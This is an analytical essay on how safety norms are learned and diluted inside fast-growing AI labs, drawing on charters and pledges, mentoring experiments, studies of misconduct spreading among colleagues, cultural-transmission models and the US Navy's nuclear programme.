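Staff learn how much a document matters when their leaders appear to violate it. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, and executives warned that the company might collapse. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. They complained that the board had told executives that letting the company be destroyed would be consistent with the mission, and they accused the board of not caring about it.

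The board could have found support in the Charter, where OpenAI says it will consider its mission fulfilled if its work helps others achieve the same outcome. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who sided with Altman, as saying that "our goal isn't to be the ones to build it". The employees could reply that a ruined company would help nobody build AGI safely. Many also owned shares that would have become worthless. Both sides could appeal to the same mission, so the Charter couldn't settle the dispute, and the staff won because the company couldn't run without them.

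The Charter's more specific promise, to stop competing with a safer rival, has been more useful to critics, though the best-documented ones had already left OpenAI. In April 2025, twelve former employees asked to file a brief in Musk's lawsuit, which challenged OpenAI's plan to take control of the business away from its nonprofit parent. They argued that a company run for shareholders could no longer credibly make that promise, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI employees say Sam Altman misled them*. Some had reportedly turned down Google or Anthropic because they believed the nonprofit's oversight would keep OpenAI's work ethical.

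Todor Markov, one of the twelve former OpenAI employees, declared that the company had used the Charter as "a smoke screen, something to attract and retain idealistic talent". Goldman (2025), in *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit*, notes that he had since joined Anthropic, which might make him a harsher critic. But much of his savings was in OpenAI shares, so he stood to lose money if the suit succeeded. OpenAI replied that its nonprofit would remain and its mission would not change.

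The forum post *Ex-OpenAI employee amici leave to file denied* reports that the court refused the brief because it contained factual assertions and didn't help with the legal questions. The former staff still got part of what they wanted. OpenAI dropped its original plan, the nonprofit kept the power to appoint the company's directors, and a lawyer in the Delaware attorney general's office called the Charter "one of the key concessions that we got", as Not For Private Gain reports. How much the twelve contributed is unclear, because the attorney general had been reviewing the plan since October 2024 and other groups were pressing the same points. But they could at least quote a specific promise from the Charter, and officials with power over the company cared about that document.

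A current employee who objects to a release needs someone who can stop it, which at OpenAI could be the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee. Not For Private Gain's *Sept 2026 update* (2026) reports that the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in Musk's lawsuit that the committee had twice formally requested model delays and met no pushback. The group found this encouraging but still saw signs that the nonprofit wasn't overseeing the company independently enough. Without more details, outsiders can't tell whether an employee's objection prompted either request.

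Amodei has sometimes explained an apparent contradiction to staff himself. In July 2025 WIRED published a Slack message in which he told them that Anthropic would seek investment from Gulf states, although he had written publicly that democracies should lead in AI. He admitted that the money would probably enrich dictators and that he wasn't happy about it, but argued that a company could hardly operate on the principle that no bad person should ever benefit from its success. Employees who opposed the deal could at least argue with his real reasons. Newcomers also learned from the message that the company may set aside a principle when following it requires too great a sacrifice, and an engineer could apply that lesson to an unfinished safety test.

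In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the pause pledge from its Responsible Scaling Policy, citing competition and a lack of regulation. This was a harder case because it concerned safety directly. An employee who objected could quote the old pledge, and a colleague could appeal to the mission, which Anthropic calls the final arbiter, and reply that stopping alone would only leave the most powerful models to less careful companies. Both could be sincere, and a newcomer who had read every document might still not know which of them to believe.

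Leaders can reinterpret a mission statement without changing its wording, but they have to delete or visibly break a specific pledge to escape it, and staff can then ask why. This makes specific pledges more useful to a junior employee who wants to object, and more troublesome for the leaders who wrote them. A lab that wanted to help such employees could keep every old version of its policies available, along with its reasons for each change and the best objections staff raised at the time. Anthropic's notebook channels could serve this purpose if people who opposed the 2026 change wrote their objections there instead of waiting until they resigned.

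## Learning safety norms from experienced colleagues

A new engineer can read the mission statement, the safety policies and two years of Slack arguments and still not know which of them her colleagues act on. She learns this mostly by watching which objections her team welcomes and which shortcuts it tolerates, much as medical students learn from their schools' hidden curriculum. When someone in a launch meeting says a test looks weak, she notices whether the team lead asks for details or moves on. She sees one colleague rerun an evaluation that already passed, and another copy last month's figure into this month's report.

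A new hire would struggle to learn some safety norms except from experienced colleagues. A policy can require a test before release, but it can't specify how thorough the test must be in every case. Shortcuts are even harder to learn about from documents because people rarely write them down. William Gerken, who studies fraud among financial advisers, says in Research Live's *Viral actions* that misconduct "is rarely formally taught".

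### Mentors and everyone else

A newcomer may learn from a mentor the lab assigns, a senior colleague she gets to know on her own, or whoever happens to work nearby. A lab can choose its assigned mentors and tell them what to discuss. It has much less control over informal mentoring, which depends on two people getting along, and a shy newcomer may never find a mentor this way. It has the least control over peer influence. Teammates pass on habits without trying to teach, and some of them may have joined only a month earlier.

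A lab's natural mentors are its veterans, who joined before a period of fast growth and learned the norms from the early staff. Outsiders can't tell from Anthropic's onboarding ads how the company chooses buddies for new hires or what it asks those buddies to do. Anthropic has grown so fast that a new hire's buddy may be nearly as new unless the company deliberately picks veterans. Outsiders also can't tell whether OpenAI or Google DeepMind pairs new engineers with veterans.

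What the pair do together also matters. A company would record it as mentoring if a buddy explained the expenses system to a newcomer or if a veteran brought her along to a release decision, but only the veteran would show her how colleagues behave when a test delays a launch.

### Mentoring before hiring

The best-documented mentoring at the labs happens before people join the staff. Anthropic started its Fellows Program as a pilot in which 10 to 15 people would spend six months on safety research with mentors from the company. The fellowship now lasts four months, and Anthropic reports that more than 200 people have taken part since early 2025. Each fellow chooses from projects that mentors pitch and develops the project with the mentor, usually aiming to publish the results.

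More than 35% of fellows from past cohorts went on to work full-time on AI safety at Anthropic. An Anthropic job posting puts the figure at over 40% for earlier cohorts, but that counts job offers, some of which were presumably declined. If 35% of 200 fellows joined, that would be about 70 people, or a little over 1% of the 5,300 employees Anthropic had when it went public. So the fellowship may supply a good part of a safety research team, but most new employees arrive without it. The fellowship has started to reach other kinds of engineers. USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026) lists tracks in reinforcement learning and machine-learning systems performance as well as in safety.

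The fellowship also serves as mission screening. Anthropic looks for applicants who want to reduce catastrophic risks from AI and would be interested in a full-time job there. A mentor then has four months to see how a fellow handles a disappointing result, which is much harder to rehearse than an interview answer. But fellows know that a job may follow, so they have a reason to behave especially well. If a former fellow is a careful employee, it is hard to say whether Anthropic taught her to be careful or picked her because she already was.

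Fellows probably see few decisions in which safety conflicts with money. According to a copy of Anthropic's 2026 posting, they mainly use public models and other outside infrastructure. They can learn whether a good researcher asks for another control experiment before believing a welcome result, but may never see anyone hold back a product over safety concerns.

MATS, a nonprofit that trains AI safety researchers, runs a similar programme independently of the labs. Its mentors include researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. It now holds three fellowships a year, and the autumn 2026 fellowship lasts ten weeks. About 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 programme, and MATS made about 120 offers. More than 500 researchers have taken part. MATS says 80% of those who finished before 2025 work directly on AI safety or security. That figure doesn't show how many joined frontier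 labs, since people also do such work at nonprofits, startups and government institutes.

Some alumni take what they learned to teams outside safety. In a 2024 survey by MATS, two said they were working at Anthropic on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from an enormous body of text. When a later survey asked alumni how the programme had helped them, 32 of the 123 who replied mentioned better skills, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. The references may be useful to a lab because the mentor has seen the candidate work. But the survey didn't measure whether fellows picked up their mentors' habits of caution, and successful alumni were probably more likely to answer it.

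### Who accepts a mentor

Fellows compete for mentors, but new employees may not want one. The best experiment on workplace mentoring suggests that people who decline mentoring can be those who would gain most from it.

*Should Human Capital Development Programs be Mandatory or Voluntary?* describes a mentoring experiment that Jason Sandvik, Richard Saouma, Nathan Seegert and Christopher Stanton ran in 2019 at an American call centre that sells television and internet subscriptions. The 591 new sales agents joined in 52 groups. In 21 randomly chosen groups, the company gave about half the agents a mentor without asking whether they wanted one. In the other 31, it asked first and then gave mentors to a random selection of the volunteers. The mentors were experienced agents with no authority over the newcomers. Each pair had to meet for half an hour a week for four weeks and write down what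 they discussed.

When mentoring was mandatory, agents with a mentor brought in 19% more revenue a day over their first two months than agents without one. About 45% of the productivity gains lasted through their first six months. When mentoring was optional, having a mentor made no detectable difference among those who volunteered. The 17% who declined were the weakest sellers, with revenue 23% to 30% below that of volunteers who didn't get a mentor. In the mandatory groups, agents who resembled those who declined gained the most.

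The researchers estimate that differences in who volunteered explain about a third of the gap between the two versions of the programme. Much of the rest may come from how the company presented it, because agents in the mandatory groups met their mentors more often. Agents offered optional mentoring may have assumed that the company didn't think it important.

A lab that offers mentoring only on request could have the same problem. An engineer who comes from a company that releases software every week may not realize she has anything to learn about holding back a launch. *Should Workplace Programs be Voluntary or Mandatory?* (Sandvik, Saouma and colleagues, 2021), an earlier analysis of the experiment, also reports a survey of American workers. In the survey, 59% of mentoring programmes were voluntary, and 27% of the people who could join a voluntary one didn't. Nearly half of those who stayed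 out cited timing or inconvenience. Mentors need time too. The call centre gave them about $10 in company credit for each meeting and told them that good mentoring would help them get promoted.

The experiment measured sales, which may have little to do with norms. An agent can sell more by explaining the packages clearly or by pressing callers to buy things they don't need, and the revenue figures look the same. The experiment does show that about two hours with an experienced peer can change how a newcomer works for months, which helps a lab only if the peer has good habits.

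### How bad habits spread

Researchers can seldom observe the same person working among careful colleagues and then among careless ones. Pierce and Snyder (2008) did this in *Ethical Spillovers in Firms*, using records of more than three million vehicle-emissions tests from a northern US state. A dishonest inspector can pass a polluting car by temporarily adjusting it or by testing a cleaner car in its place. Garages have a reason to tolerate this because customers tend to return to a garage that passes their cars.

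Pierce and Snyder studied 1,104 inspectors who worked at more than one site in 2003 and 2004. For each site, they calculated how often the other inspectors passed cars, adjusting for the cars' age, model and mileage. They then compared each inspector's own pass rate across sites. When the new site's rate was 10% higher, the inspector's own rate rose by 1.78%, or about 18% of the way towards that of their new colleagues.

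Inspectors who moved between sites changed their behavior almost immediately rather than gradually. Pierce and Snyder inferred that the sites were changing what inspectors did more than what they believed. The shift was much bigger at large sites, roughly 40% of the difference compared with 12% at small ones. But inspectors chose their own moves, and the data can't separate the example set by colleagues from a site's pay or its managers' instructions.

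Market pressure can change the practices that new hires copy. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues later studied 28 million tests at more than 11,000 sites and found that inspections were more lenient at sites that faced more competition. If a lab team shortens its tests to keep up with a rival, everyone who joins afterwards may think the shorter tests are normal.

*Is Fraud Contagious?* (Dimmock, Gerken and Graham, 2018) came closer to isolating the influence of colleagues by studying mergers between financial advisory firms, which gave advisers new colleagues they hadn't chosen. Suppose two firms with branches in Atlanta and Boston merge, and only the first firm's Atlanta advisers have a history of misconduct. The second firm's Atlanta advisers now work beside them, while its Boston advisers get new colleagues with clean records. Both groups have the same employer before and after the merger,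 so if misconduct rises more in the Atlanta group than in the Boston group, firm-wide pay and rules can't explain the difference.

Dimmock and colleagues found that financial advisers were 37% more likely to commit misconduct if their new colleagues had a history of it. If 10 advisers in 1,000 would otherwise have committed misconduct, that means about 14. *How One Bad Employee Can Corrupt a Whole Team* (Dimmock and Gerken, 2018) estimates that each case leads to another 0.59 cases through this influence. The study counted only complaints that the adviser settled for at least $10,000 or lost in arbitration, so it missed any misconduct that clients never noticed. It also found a stronger effect between demographically similar colleagues. Good and bad habits might therefore spread faster in a lab whose staff have much in common than in a more varied one.

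Advisers may learn from colleagues that cheating is profitable and how to avoid getting caught, or they may come to see it as normal. A lab engineer might likewise learn which evaluation nobody checks, or conclude that everyone rounds results in the model's favour. Reminding her of the rule would help little if she has learned which evaluation goes unchecked, because she already knows the rule.

Dimmock and Gerken think people pick up bad behaviour from colleagues more easily than good behaviour. This may be because a shortcut visibly saves time, while a colleague who quietly reruns a test just looks slow. Experienced staff could make their caution easier to copy by explaining it as they work, for example by telling a newcomer why they doubt a result that everyone else has accepted.

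Who leaves also affects whom newcomers can learn from. *Employee Misconduct Declines Post-Merger* describes Heather Tookes and Emmanuel Yimfor's study of 510 mergers, which found that reports of misconduct fell by 17% to 22% in the three years after a deal. This was largely because advisers with bad records left. Many of them kept breaking the rules at their next firm and may have taught others there to do the same. In a 2015 draft of their paper, Dimmock and colleagues report that after the industry expelled Stratton Oakmont, a notoriously fraudulent brokerage, its advisers found jobs elsewhere and their new colleagues soon began committing similar frauds.

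Honest people may leave too. According to *Misconduct and market implications* (2026), a significant share of the money that financial advisers manage follows them when they switch firms, so an honest adviser who dislikes what colleagues are doing can often afford to leave. If a lab team gets used to cutting corners, its most careful members may also move elsewhere, and newcomers would lose the people whose example could have corrected the habit.

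### How far good values hold up

Colleagues may influence even an engineer with strong values. Suppose she reports 90% of the errors she finds in her own safety tests, then joins a team whose members report only 50% of theirs. She would report about 83% if she adjusted as much as the average emissions inspector, and about 74% if she adjusted as much as inspectors at large sites. A careless engineer who reported 50% and joined a team that reported 90% would improve to between 57% and 66%.

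Nobody has measured this effect at a lab, where it could be larger or smaller. But on these figures both engineers stay closer to their old habits than to their new team's, so it matters a lot whom the lab hires. Pierce and Snyder likewise advise managers to screen out people whose beliefs clash severely with the organization's norms. However, a values interview gives a lab much weaker evidence than Pierce and Snyder had, because they could see how inspectors behaved over hundreds of tests.

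The example also shows why a lab shouldn't rely on good hires alone. A fall from 90% to 74% means the engineer now keeps quiet about 26 errors in every 100 instead of 10. She may not think her values have changed, but a newcomer who joins the team the following month will see only how she behaves now.

So a lab has reason to check its teams as well as its candidates. It could copy Pierce and Snyder's method by following engineers who transfer between teams. If people who join a particular team start reporting fewer of their own errors, the problem is probably the team. The lab could also repeat a random sample of safety tests that a team had marked as passed. When Massachusetts retested cars that private garages had inspected, it found substantially higher emissions.

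### When newcomers ask Claude instead

All of this assumes that newcomers spend time with their colleagues, and some Anthropic employees now spend less. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them about how AI had changed their work. Staff now asked Claude first when they had questions they used to ask each other. One employee took 80% to 90% of their questions to Claude. Another relied on teammates 80% less than before but called the remaining 20% "crucial".

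About half of respondents reported no change in how they worked with their teams. Others had less contact with colleagues, and several mentioned the effect on mentoring. One senior engineer was sad that junior staff asked questions less often, but thought the junior staff got better answers and learned faster.

Anthropic interviewed the first 53 people who responded, and they weren't anonymous, so some may have hesitated to criticize their employer's main product. The evidence on mentoring comes only from these interviews, because the questionnaire, Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, has no question about mentoring or norms. Anthropic doesn't report how many people had less mentoring. The interviews are also more than a year old. Staff were then using Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, and newer models can answer many more of a junior engineer's questions, so mentoring has probably declined further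 since.

Newcomers do gain something from asking Claude instead of a colleague. They can ask a basic question at midnight, and one employee was glad not to feel bad about taking up a colleague's time. If Claude can search the company's internal writing, it can find a policy and the reasons for it in seconds. It could also protect a newcomer on a careless team. If her teammates tell her that nobody runs a certain test any more, she can check whether the lab still requires it without challenging them.

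When a new hire asks a colleague for help, the colleague also learns about the problem. Suppose a new engineer notices odd numbers in a safety test and asks a veteran about them. They find a bug, and the veteran, now aware that the test was wrong, may ask which reports relied on it. If the engineer asks Claude instead, she may have a fix in five minutes and move on, and nobody else learns that last month's result made a model look safer than it was. Anthropic could set Claude up to remind her to report the error, but she could ignore that reminder more easily than a question from someone she will see again tomorrow.

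She also needs experience to judge Claude's answers. A security engineer told the interviewers that Claude had once proposed a solution that was "really smart in the dangerous way", like something a very talented junior engineer might suggest. A newcomer might not have seen the danger. Other employees worried about losing what they used to learn by accident while struggling with a hard bug. Someone who has never struggled with a faulty evaluation may find it harder to spot one.

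Disagreements among colleagues are also useful to a newcomer. If one veteran would delay a launch over a borderline result and another wouldn't, she learns that the lab hasn't settled the question. If everyone asks the same model instead, a mistaken account of a norm can reach the whole company at once. The lab also trains the model, so an engineer who suspects that her employer is breaking its own rules would be consulting her employer's product. Claude can help her write an objection, but it can't tell her from experience how her manager will react or back her up in the meeting as a respected colleague could.

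In *Why Your Mentoring Program Should Be Mandatory* (American Association for Physician Leadership, 2022), Stanton, one of the researchers behind the call-centre experiment, argues that when staff mingle less because of remote work, employers need to make sure new people spend time with top performers. His reasoning also applies when new hires take their casual questions to an AI model. A lab could leave most questions about code to Claude and schedule time with veterans for judgements such as whether a test result is strong enough to justify a release. It would have to choose those veterans carefully, because its top performers by the usual measures may be the engineers who launch the most products, and some of them may have done so by cutting tests short.

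## Whether these methods hold at thousands of hires

Interviews, mentoring and colleagues' everyday example all depend on people who already hold a lab's norms, and a lab that hires quickly has fewer of them for each newcomer. A research group of 40 can absorb two recruits a month without planning for it, but for much of 2026 Anthropic added about 13 people per calendar day.

### How new the workforce is

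Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had about 2,500 employees. By 30 September it had about 5,300, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026). Reporters were still using that number when the company went public in November. Between February and September, the staff grew by 2,800 in roughly seven months. Even if nobody had left, 53% of the staff in September would have been newcomers, with 0.9 established employees for each new one. Some people did leave, so the newcomers' share was probably a little higher.

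The February figure is imprecise, however. Fortune (2026) still reported "more than 2,500 employees" in late August, which suggests that journalists kept repeating an old, rounded number. If Anthropic actually had 3,000 people in February, newcomers made up 43% of the staff in September.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026) reports that on 19 November the investor Paul Kedrosky estimated that the median employee had been at Anthropic for roughly nine months. The headcounts imply a similar figure. If Anthropic hired at a steady pace, the median employee joined in early March, a little over eight months before his estimate. But Kedrosky also worked from the company's age and growth, so his estimate doesn't independently confirm the headcounts. He added that newer employees may have received their stock at much higher prices than earlier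 ones. This could make veterans harder to imitate. A veteran who is already rich can object to a launch without worrying about her next salary, and a newcomer might conclude that objecting is safe only for people with that much money.

OpenAI has been growing quickly too. The Financial Times reported in March 2026 that it had about 4,500 employees and planned to reach 8,000 by the end of the year. If it reaches that target, 44% of its staff will have joined in about nine months. It was still recruiting in August, when FirstIn's *OpenAI hiring trends*, a page that tracks job listings, showed 749 open roles. The number of hires may differ, since a company can fill several jobs from one listing or none.

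Google DeepMind's headcount is harder to establish because its parent company, Alphabet, doesn't publish it separately, but press accounts in 2025 put it at roughly 6,000. DeepMind also grew differently, by merging with another Google research group in 2023, so many people new to DeepMind already knew Google. Reorganization may disrupt its norms more than hiring does, because it can push out experienced people or move them away from newcomers. The Straits Times' *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026) reports that Google is concentrating its AI leaders in California, that DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis has moved to a strategic role as chairman, and that some London staff are leaving.

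### What growth does to a norm

Growth could weaken a norm even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose, using invented percentages, that 80% of the 2,500 employees Anthropic had in February would hold back a launch over an unfinished safety test, and 50% of the 2,800 newcomers would. That is 2,000 of the earlier employees and 1,400 of the newcomers, or 3,400 out of 5,300. The share of staff who hold the norm would have fallen from 80% to 64%.

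The other 1,900 people can still learn. The table shows how much they would have to.

| What happens | Share of staff who hold the norm |
|---|---|
| Before the growth | 80% |
| 2,800 people join and nobody changes | 64% |
| A quarter of the people without the norm adopt it | 73% |
| 44% of the people without the norm adopt it | 80% |

The idea that newcomers start lower is a guess, but there is a reason for it. Nolan reports that most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community. Many came from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and came to treat AI as a neglected danger. Those communities can't supply thousands of engineers. In 2026 Anthropic hired about as many people every six weeks as MATS has ever trained.

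If the lab keeps doubling, the share of staff who hold the norm eventually levels off. Suppose half of each new intake holds the norm and a quarter of the people without it adopt it before the next doubling. The share slips from 73% to 71% after the next doubling and then settles at 70%. If nobody adopts the norm after joining, the share falls towards 50%, the same as among recruits. If a quarter of those without the norm adopt it but a tenth of those who hold it give it up between doublings, the share settles at about 61%.

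The lab's starting figure of 80% has no effect on any of these final figures. After enough growth, the result depends on whom the lab hires and how much they learn. The founders' convictions matter only as far as they affect those two things, so a company's origins are, on their own, weak evidence of its character after that much growth.

Averages also hide differences between teams. About eight people would hold the norm in a team of ten February employees, but about five would in a new team of one veteran and nine newcomers, and the newcomers might outvote the veteran on the first hard decision. A growing lab has many new teams like this because it creates teams to do new work. It could spread veterans evenly, but that would break up the groups that work best.

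It also doesn't help if colleagues merely copy each other. Pierce and Snyder's emissions inspectors moved about 18% of the way towards their colleagues' habits. If everyone at the lab did the same, newcomers would become slightly more careful and veterans slightly less, so the average would stay the same. It would rise only if veterans influenced newcomers more than newcomers influenced them, or if something other than colleagues pushed everyone to be more careful.

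### A model of cultural transmission

J. Richard Harrison and Glenn Carroll built both possibilities into a computer model in their 1991 article "Keeping the faith". They gave each simulated employee a score between 0 and 1 for how fully the employee accepted the culture management wanted. Hiring, socialization and turnover then changed the scores across the organization.

The simulated company hires from a pool of applicants with a given average score, and it can be more or less selective about fit. Once people join, management pulls their scores up towards 1, while colleagues pull them towards the colleagues' average. Both influences are strong for new employees and much weaker for long-serving ones. Employees with low scores are more likely to leave.

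A simplified version of the socialization step looks like this:

new score = old score + *s* × [*m* × (1 − old score) + *p* × (colleagues' average − old score)]

Here *m* is the strength of management's influence, *p* is the strength of colleagues' influence, and *s* is how open the employee is to both, which declines with time in the job. Suppose *m* is 0.2 and *p* is 0.3. A recruit with a score of 0.50 joins a company whose staff average 0.64, and in her first few months *s* is 1. Management adds 0.10 to her score and colleagues add 0.04, which raises it to 0.64. For a veteran with a score of 0.80, *s* might be 0.1. Management raises his score a little and his colleagues lower it by about as much, so it stays at 0.80.

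Harrison and Carroll ran their model for several kinds of organization, from Japanese-style companies to entrepreneurial ones. The culture usually settled at a stable level, even when the company grew fast and many people left. Recruits are easiest to influence when they arrive, and the people who fit worst tend to leave. So rapid growth needn't destroy a culture, if real companies work as the model assumes.

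Some of the assumptions suit an AI lab well. Newcomers are probably easier to influence than veterans, and the auditors in Chatman's study who spent time with mentors came to match their firms more closely in their first year. A lab can also be selective about fit, although it judges fit less reliably when candidates have been coached.

Management's influence may weaken as the company grows. *Mission as Management* points out that Dario Amodei was spending about 40% of his time on culture when Anthropic had 2,500 people, and argues that "that math doesn't hold at 25,000". This is true of personal contact, but not of talks. A talk to 25,000 people takes no longer than a talk to 2,500, and Amodei told an interviewer that a large fraction of the company attends his. If he works 60 hours a week, 40% of that is about 1,150 hours a year. Spending ten minutes a year with each of 5,300 employees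 would take nearly 900 of those hours. With 25,000 employees it would take more than 4,000 hours, which exceeds his whole working year. So as the company grows, most staff will know Amodei's views only from broadcasts, and managers who may themselves be new will decide what those views mean for a particular launch.

The model also assumes that management keeps promoting the same norms. In February 2026, just before more than half of its present staff arrived, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, so an engineer who joined in 2024 and one who joined in the summer of 2026 learned different versions of what the company would do. Efficient socialization spreads whatever management currently wants, so it would have taught thousands of people the newer version as quickly as the older one.

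Turnover may not work as the model assumes either. In the model, people who don't accept the culture leave, which helps preserve it. At a lab, valuable unvested shares can keep such people in their jobs for years, and some of those who do leave take the safety norms more seriously than their managers do and leave for that reason.

A later model weakens the idea that everyone learns from the average colleague. In *The dynamics of cultural influence networks*, Carroll and Harrison let each person's influence on another change with how culturally similar the two are. This suggests that newcomers to a lab who joined in the same month and share an outlook might listen mainly to each other. Anthropic's job titles may make that slightly more likely. *Mission as Management* reports that every technical employee there, from new hire to founding executive, has the title "Member of Technical Staff".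 Equal titles may make it easier for a junior engineer to argue with a senior one, but they also make it harder for her to tell which colleagues learned the norms from the founders.

A model that gives each person a single score can't show conflicts among that person's beliefs. *Dynamics of organizational culture* (Ellinas, Allan and Johansson, 2017) gives each simulated employee a network of beliefs, based on a survey of 49 people at a British insurer about how their company handled risk. An employee could accept a colleague's belief because it fitted with her own, or because her peers and superiors held it even though it didn't fit. In this model, an organization could look increasingly united while its members' own beliefs became less consistent. The researchers had to assume how the beliefs were connected, so the result shows that this can happen but can't be used to estimate how often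 it does.

The same could happen in a lab's staff surveys. The share of staff who agree that anyone may delay a launch could rise from 70% to 90% in a year, while many of them also come to believe that good engineers don't miss deadlines. The results would look excellent, but they wouldn't show which belief people would act on when delaying a launch meant missing a deadline.

### The supply of interviewers

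Harrison and Carroll's simulated company can be as selective about its ten-thousandth recruit as about its tenth, but a real lab needs people to do the selecting. SignalFire's *What startups can learn from Anthropic's 80% talent retention rate* (2025) quotes Nick Lewis, then head of recruiting for Anthropic's sales and related teams, as saying that interviewers must have spent at least 30 days at the company and completed "rigorous, multi-stage training". The article is flattering and aims to teach startups how to hire. It doesn't describe what the training contains.

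A rough calculation suggests how many culture interviewers Anthropic needed in 2026. SignalFire reports an 88% acceptance rate for technical job offers, so hiring 2,800 people would have taken about 3,200 offers. If half of the candidates who sat the culture interview got an offer, Anthropic held about 6,400 of these interviews in 31 weeks, or just over 200 a week. If each interviewer did two a week, Anthropic would have needed around 100 interviewers. If only one candidate in five got an offer, it would have needed about 260, or roughly one in ten of its February staff.

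These numbers are manageable. Anthropic could probably have found 260 people who had been there much longer than 30 days, and perhaps it did, since Lewis was describing a minimum. But under that minimum, someone could start judging candidates' values before seeing a single difficult launch. She would know what she had been taught about the culture, but very little about how colleagues behave when upholding it requires a sacrifice.

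Using only veterans as interviewers would take time from their other work. Two interviews a week, with preparation and written notes, might take half a day. The people best suited to interviewing are also the ones newcomers most need as mentors and managers most want on important releases. A lab under pressure to ship will be tempted to assign interviews to whoever has time, and those people may be the newest employees.

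### When recent hires choose the next ones

Recent hires who become interviewers can change the standard without meaning to. In the earlier example, 40 of the 100 finalists are sincere about safety. An interviewer who holds the norm passes 80% of the sincere finalists and 30% of the others. An interviewer who doesn't hold it might be unable to tell the groups apart and pass 60% of both.

If 80% of the interviewers hold the norm, 58% of the people they hire will be sincere. If the lab then draws its next interviewers from those recruits, only 58% of the new interviewers will hold the norm, and 53% of the people they hire will be sincere. The share of sincere hires falls to 52% in the next round and settles at about 51%. If the lab had kept its original mix of interviewers, the share would have stayed at 58%.

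The drift in this example is modest and soon stops, because careless interviewers only fail to tell sincere candidates from insincere ones. It would go further if they preferred insincere candidates, for instance because cautious answers struck them as naive. The drift would also be hard for a recruiter to notice in the weekly figures, because the share of finalists who pass rises only from 52% to 55%.

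A structured interview can slow this because less depends on the interviewer's own outlook. Veterans could also rescore a random sample of interviews from the transcripts, without seeing the first score. If newer interviewers consistently gave higher marks for the same answers, the lab would know before it had hired another thousand people.

### The US Navy's nuclear programme

The US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme has screened people for character, trained thousands of them to run a dangerous technology, and kept its standards after its founder, Hyman Rickover, left in 1982. Rickover led the programme for about three decades and personally interviewed the thousands of officers who wanted to join it.

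Rickover used strange interview methods. He sat some candidates in a chair with shortened front legs, so that they kept sliding forward, and sent others to stand in a closet and think about a poor answer. Jimmy Carter, the future president, wrote in a memoir that Rickover asked him whether he had done his best at the Naval Academy. Carter was about to say yes, but admitted that he hadn't always. Rickover asked "Why not?" and turned away. Carter got the job, so his unflattering answer evidently didn't disqualify him.

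While Rickover was interviewing officers, the Navy commissioned 41 nuclear submarines armed with ballistic missiles between the end of 1959 and 1967, each with two crews. He could interview all the officers partly because they were a small fraction of the people involved. Enlisted sailors did most of the hands-on work with the reactors, and the Navy selected them through tests and training instead.

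That training is far longer than anything the labs have described. Officers and enlisted operators both spend about six months in the classroom at Nuclear Power School, then about six more learning to run a working training reactor. On their ship or submarine, they must qualify again on its equipment before they can stand watch alone. Everyone learns the same procedures and the same reasons for them.

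Research favours structured interviews, but Rickover improvised his and used no fixed scale. They quite possibly mattered less than the year of training and the inspections that followed. They may have worked mainly by showing recruits that the head of the programme cared who joined.

When Rickover retired in 1982, President Reagan signed an executive order that kept the programme's structure in place, and Congress later wrote it into law. The director is a four-star admiral who serves for eight years, long enough to outlast most of the politicians and senior officers who might want to cut corners. Directors have continued to interview officer candidates themselves. The Navy thus attached Rickover's authority to the director's office, whereas a company might have relied on finding a similar successor.

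The Navy says its reactors have run for more than 7,000 reactor-years without a reactor accident. Two of its nuclear submarines, USS Thresher and USS Scorpion, sank with their entire crews in 1963 and 1968, but the Navy doesn't attribute either loss to a reactor. Scorpion's shortened overhaul suggests strict norms about reactors didn't spread by themselves to the rest of the submarine. A lab could have the same problem if its evaluation team is scrupulous but its product teams aren't.

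Even inside the reactor programme, people have broken the rules together. In 2007, sailors on the submarine USS Hampton skipped daily checks of the reactor's cooling water chemistry for about a month and agreed among themselves to falsify the records. They had been through the full training and worked a short distance from the reactor. A routine examination uncovered the gaps. The Navy said that nobody had been in danger, removed the captain and punished several of the crew.

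A worse case came to light in 2014 at a training site in Charleston, South Carolina, where sailors learn to operate reactors. Enlisted instructors had been sharing the answers to an exam they had to pass. Admiral John Richardson, then the programme's director, announced that the cheating had gone on for at least seven years. The investigation implicated 78 sailors, and the Navy moved to expel at least 34 of them. The instructors were veterans whose job was to pass on standards to newcomers, much like the mentors a lab might choose.

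The Navy learned of the ring from a sailor who reported being offered the answers, not from an inspector. One person who followed the norm was enough to end a practice that dozens had accepted, but it took seven years for such a person to get the offer and report it.

The Navy had several advantages over a frontier lab in catching and correcting these failures.

| | Navy reactor programme | Frontier labs |
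|---|---|---|
| Training before people take charge | About a year, then further qualification on board | Days of central onboarding at Anthropic, then whatever the team provides |
| Knowledge of the hazard | Decades of experience with a few reactor designs | New models every few months, which nobody fully understands |
| Outside examiners | Regular examinations, with power to stop a crew running its reactor | Few audits of how the organization handles safety |
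| Commercial pressure | No rival selling the same product | Several rivals, and stockholders |
| Ties to the job | Staff owe years of service | Staff can leave for a competitor |
| Penalties | Military discipline and criminal law | Usually dismissal at most |

A lab couldn't lock engineers into years of service and probably shouldn't want to, since the freedom to resign is one of the few ways staff can put pressure on their employer. It could copy the long training, at least for people who approve releases, if it were willing to hire more slowly. Independent examiners would be harder to arrange because the lab would have to give someone outside the company the power to delay its products.

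The Navy's greatest advantage may be that it has no commercial rivals. When Navy examiners tell a crew to stop operating its reactor, the Navy has to manage without one ship for a while, whereas a lab that delays a model can immediately lose customers to competitors. The Navy kept its norms through decades of turnover, but it had to sacrifice much less to follow them than a lab would.

### What people at the labs have reported

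Calvin French-Owen's account of OpenAI is still one of the few by a named employee about rapid growth at an AI lab. The staff roughly tripled during his year there, and when he left in 2025, he had been there longer than roughly 70% of his colleagues. Anthropic has since grown slightly faster, at a 2026 pace that would have multiplied its staff by about 3.6 if sustained for a full year.

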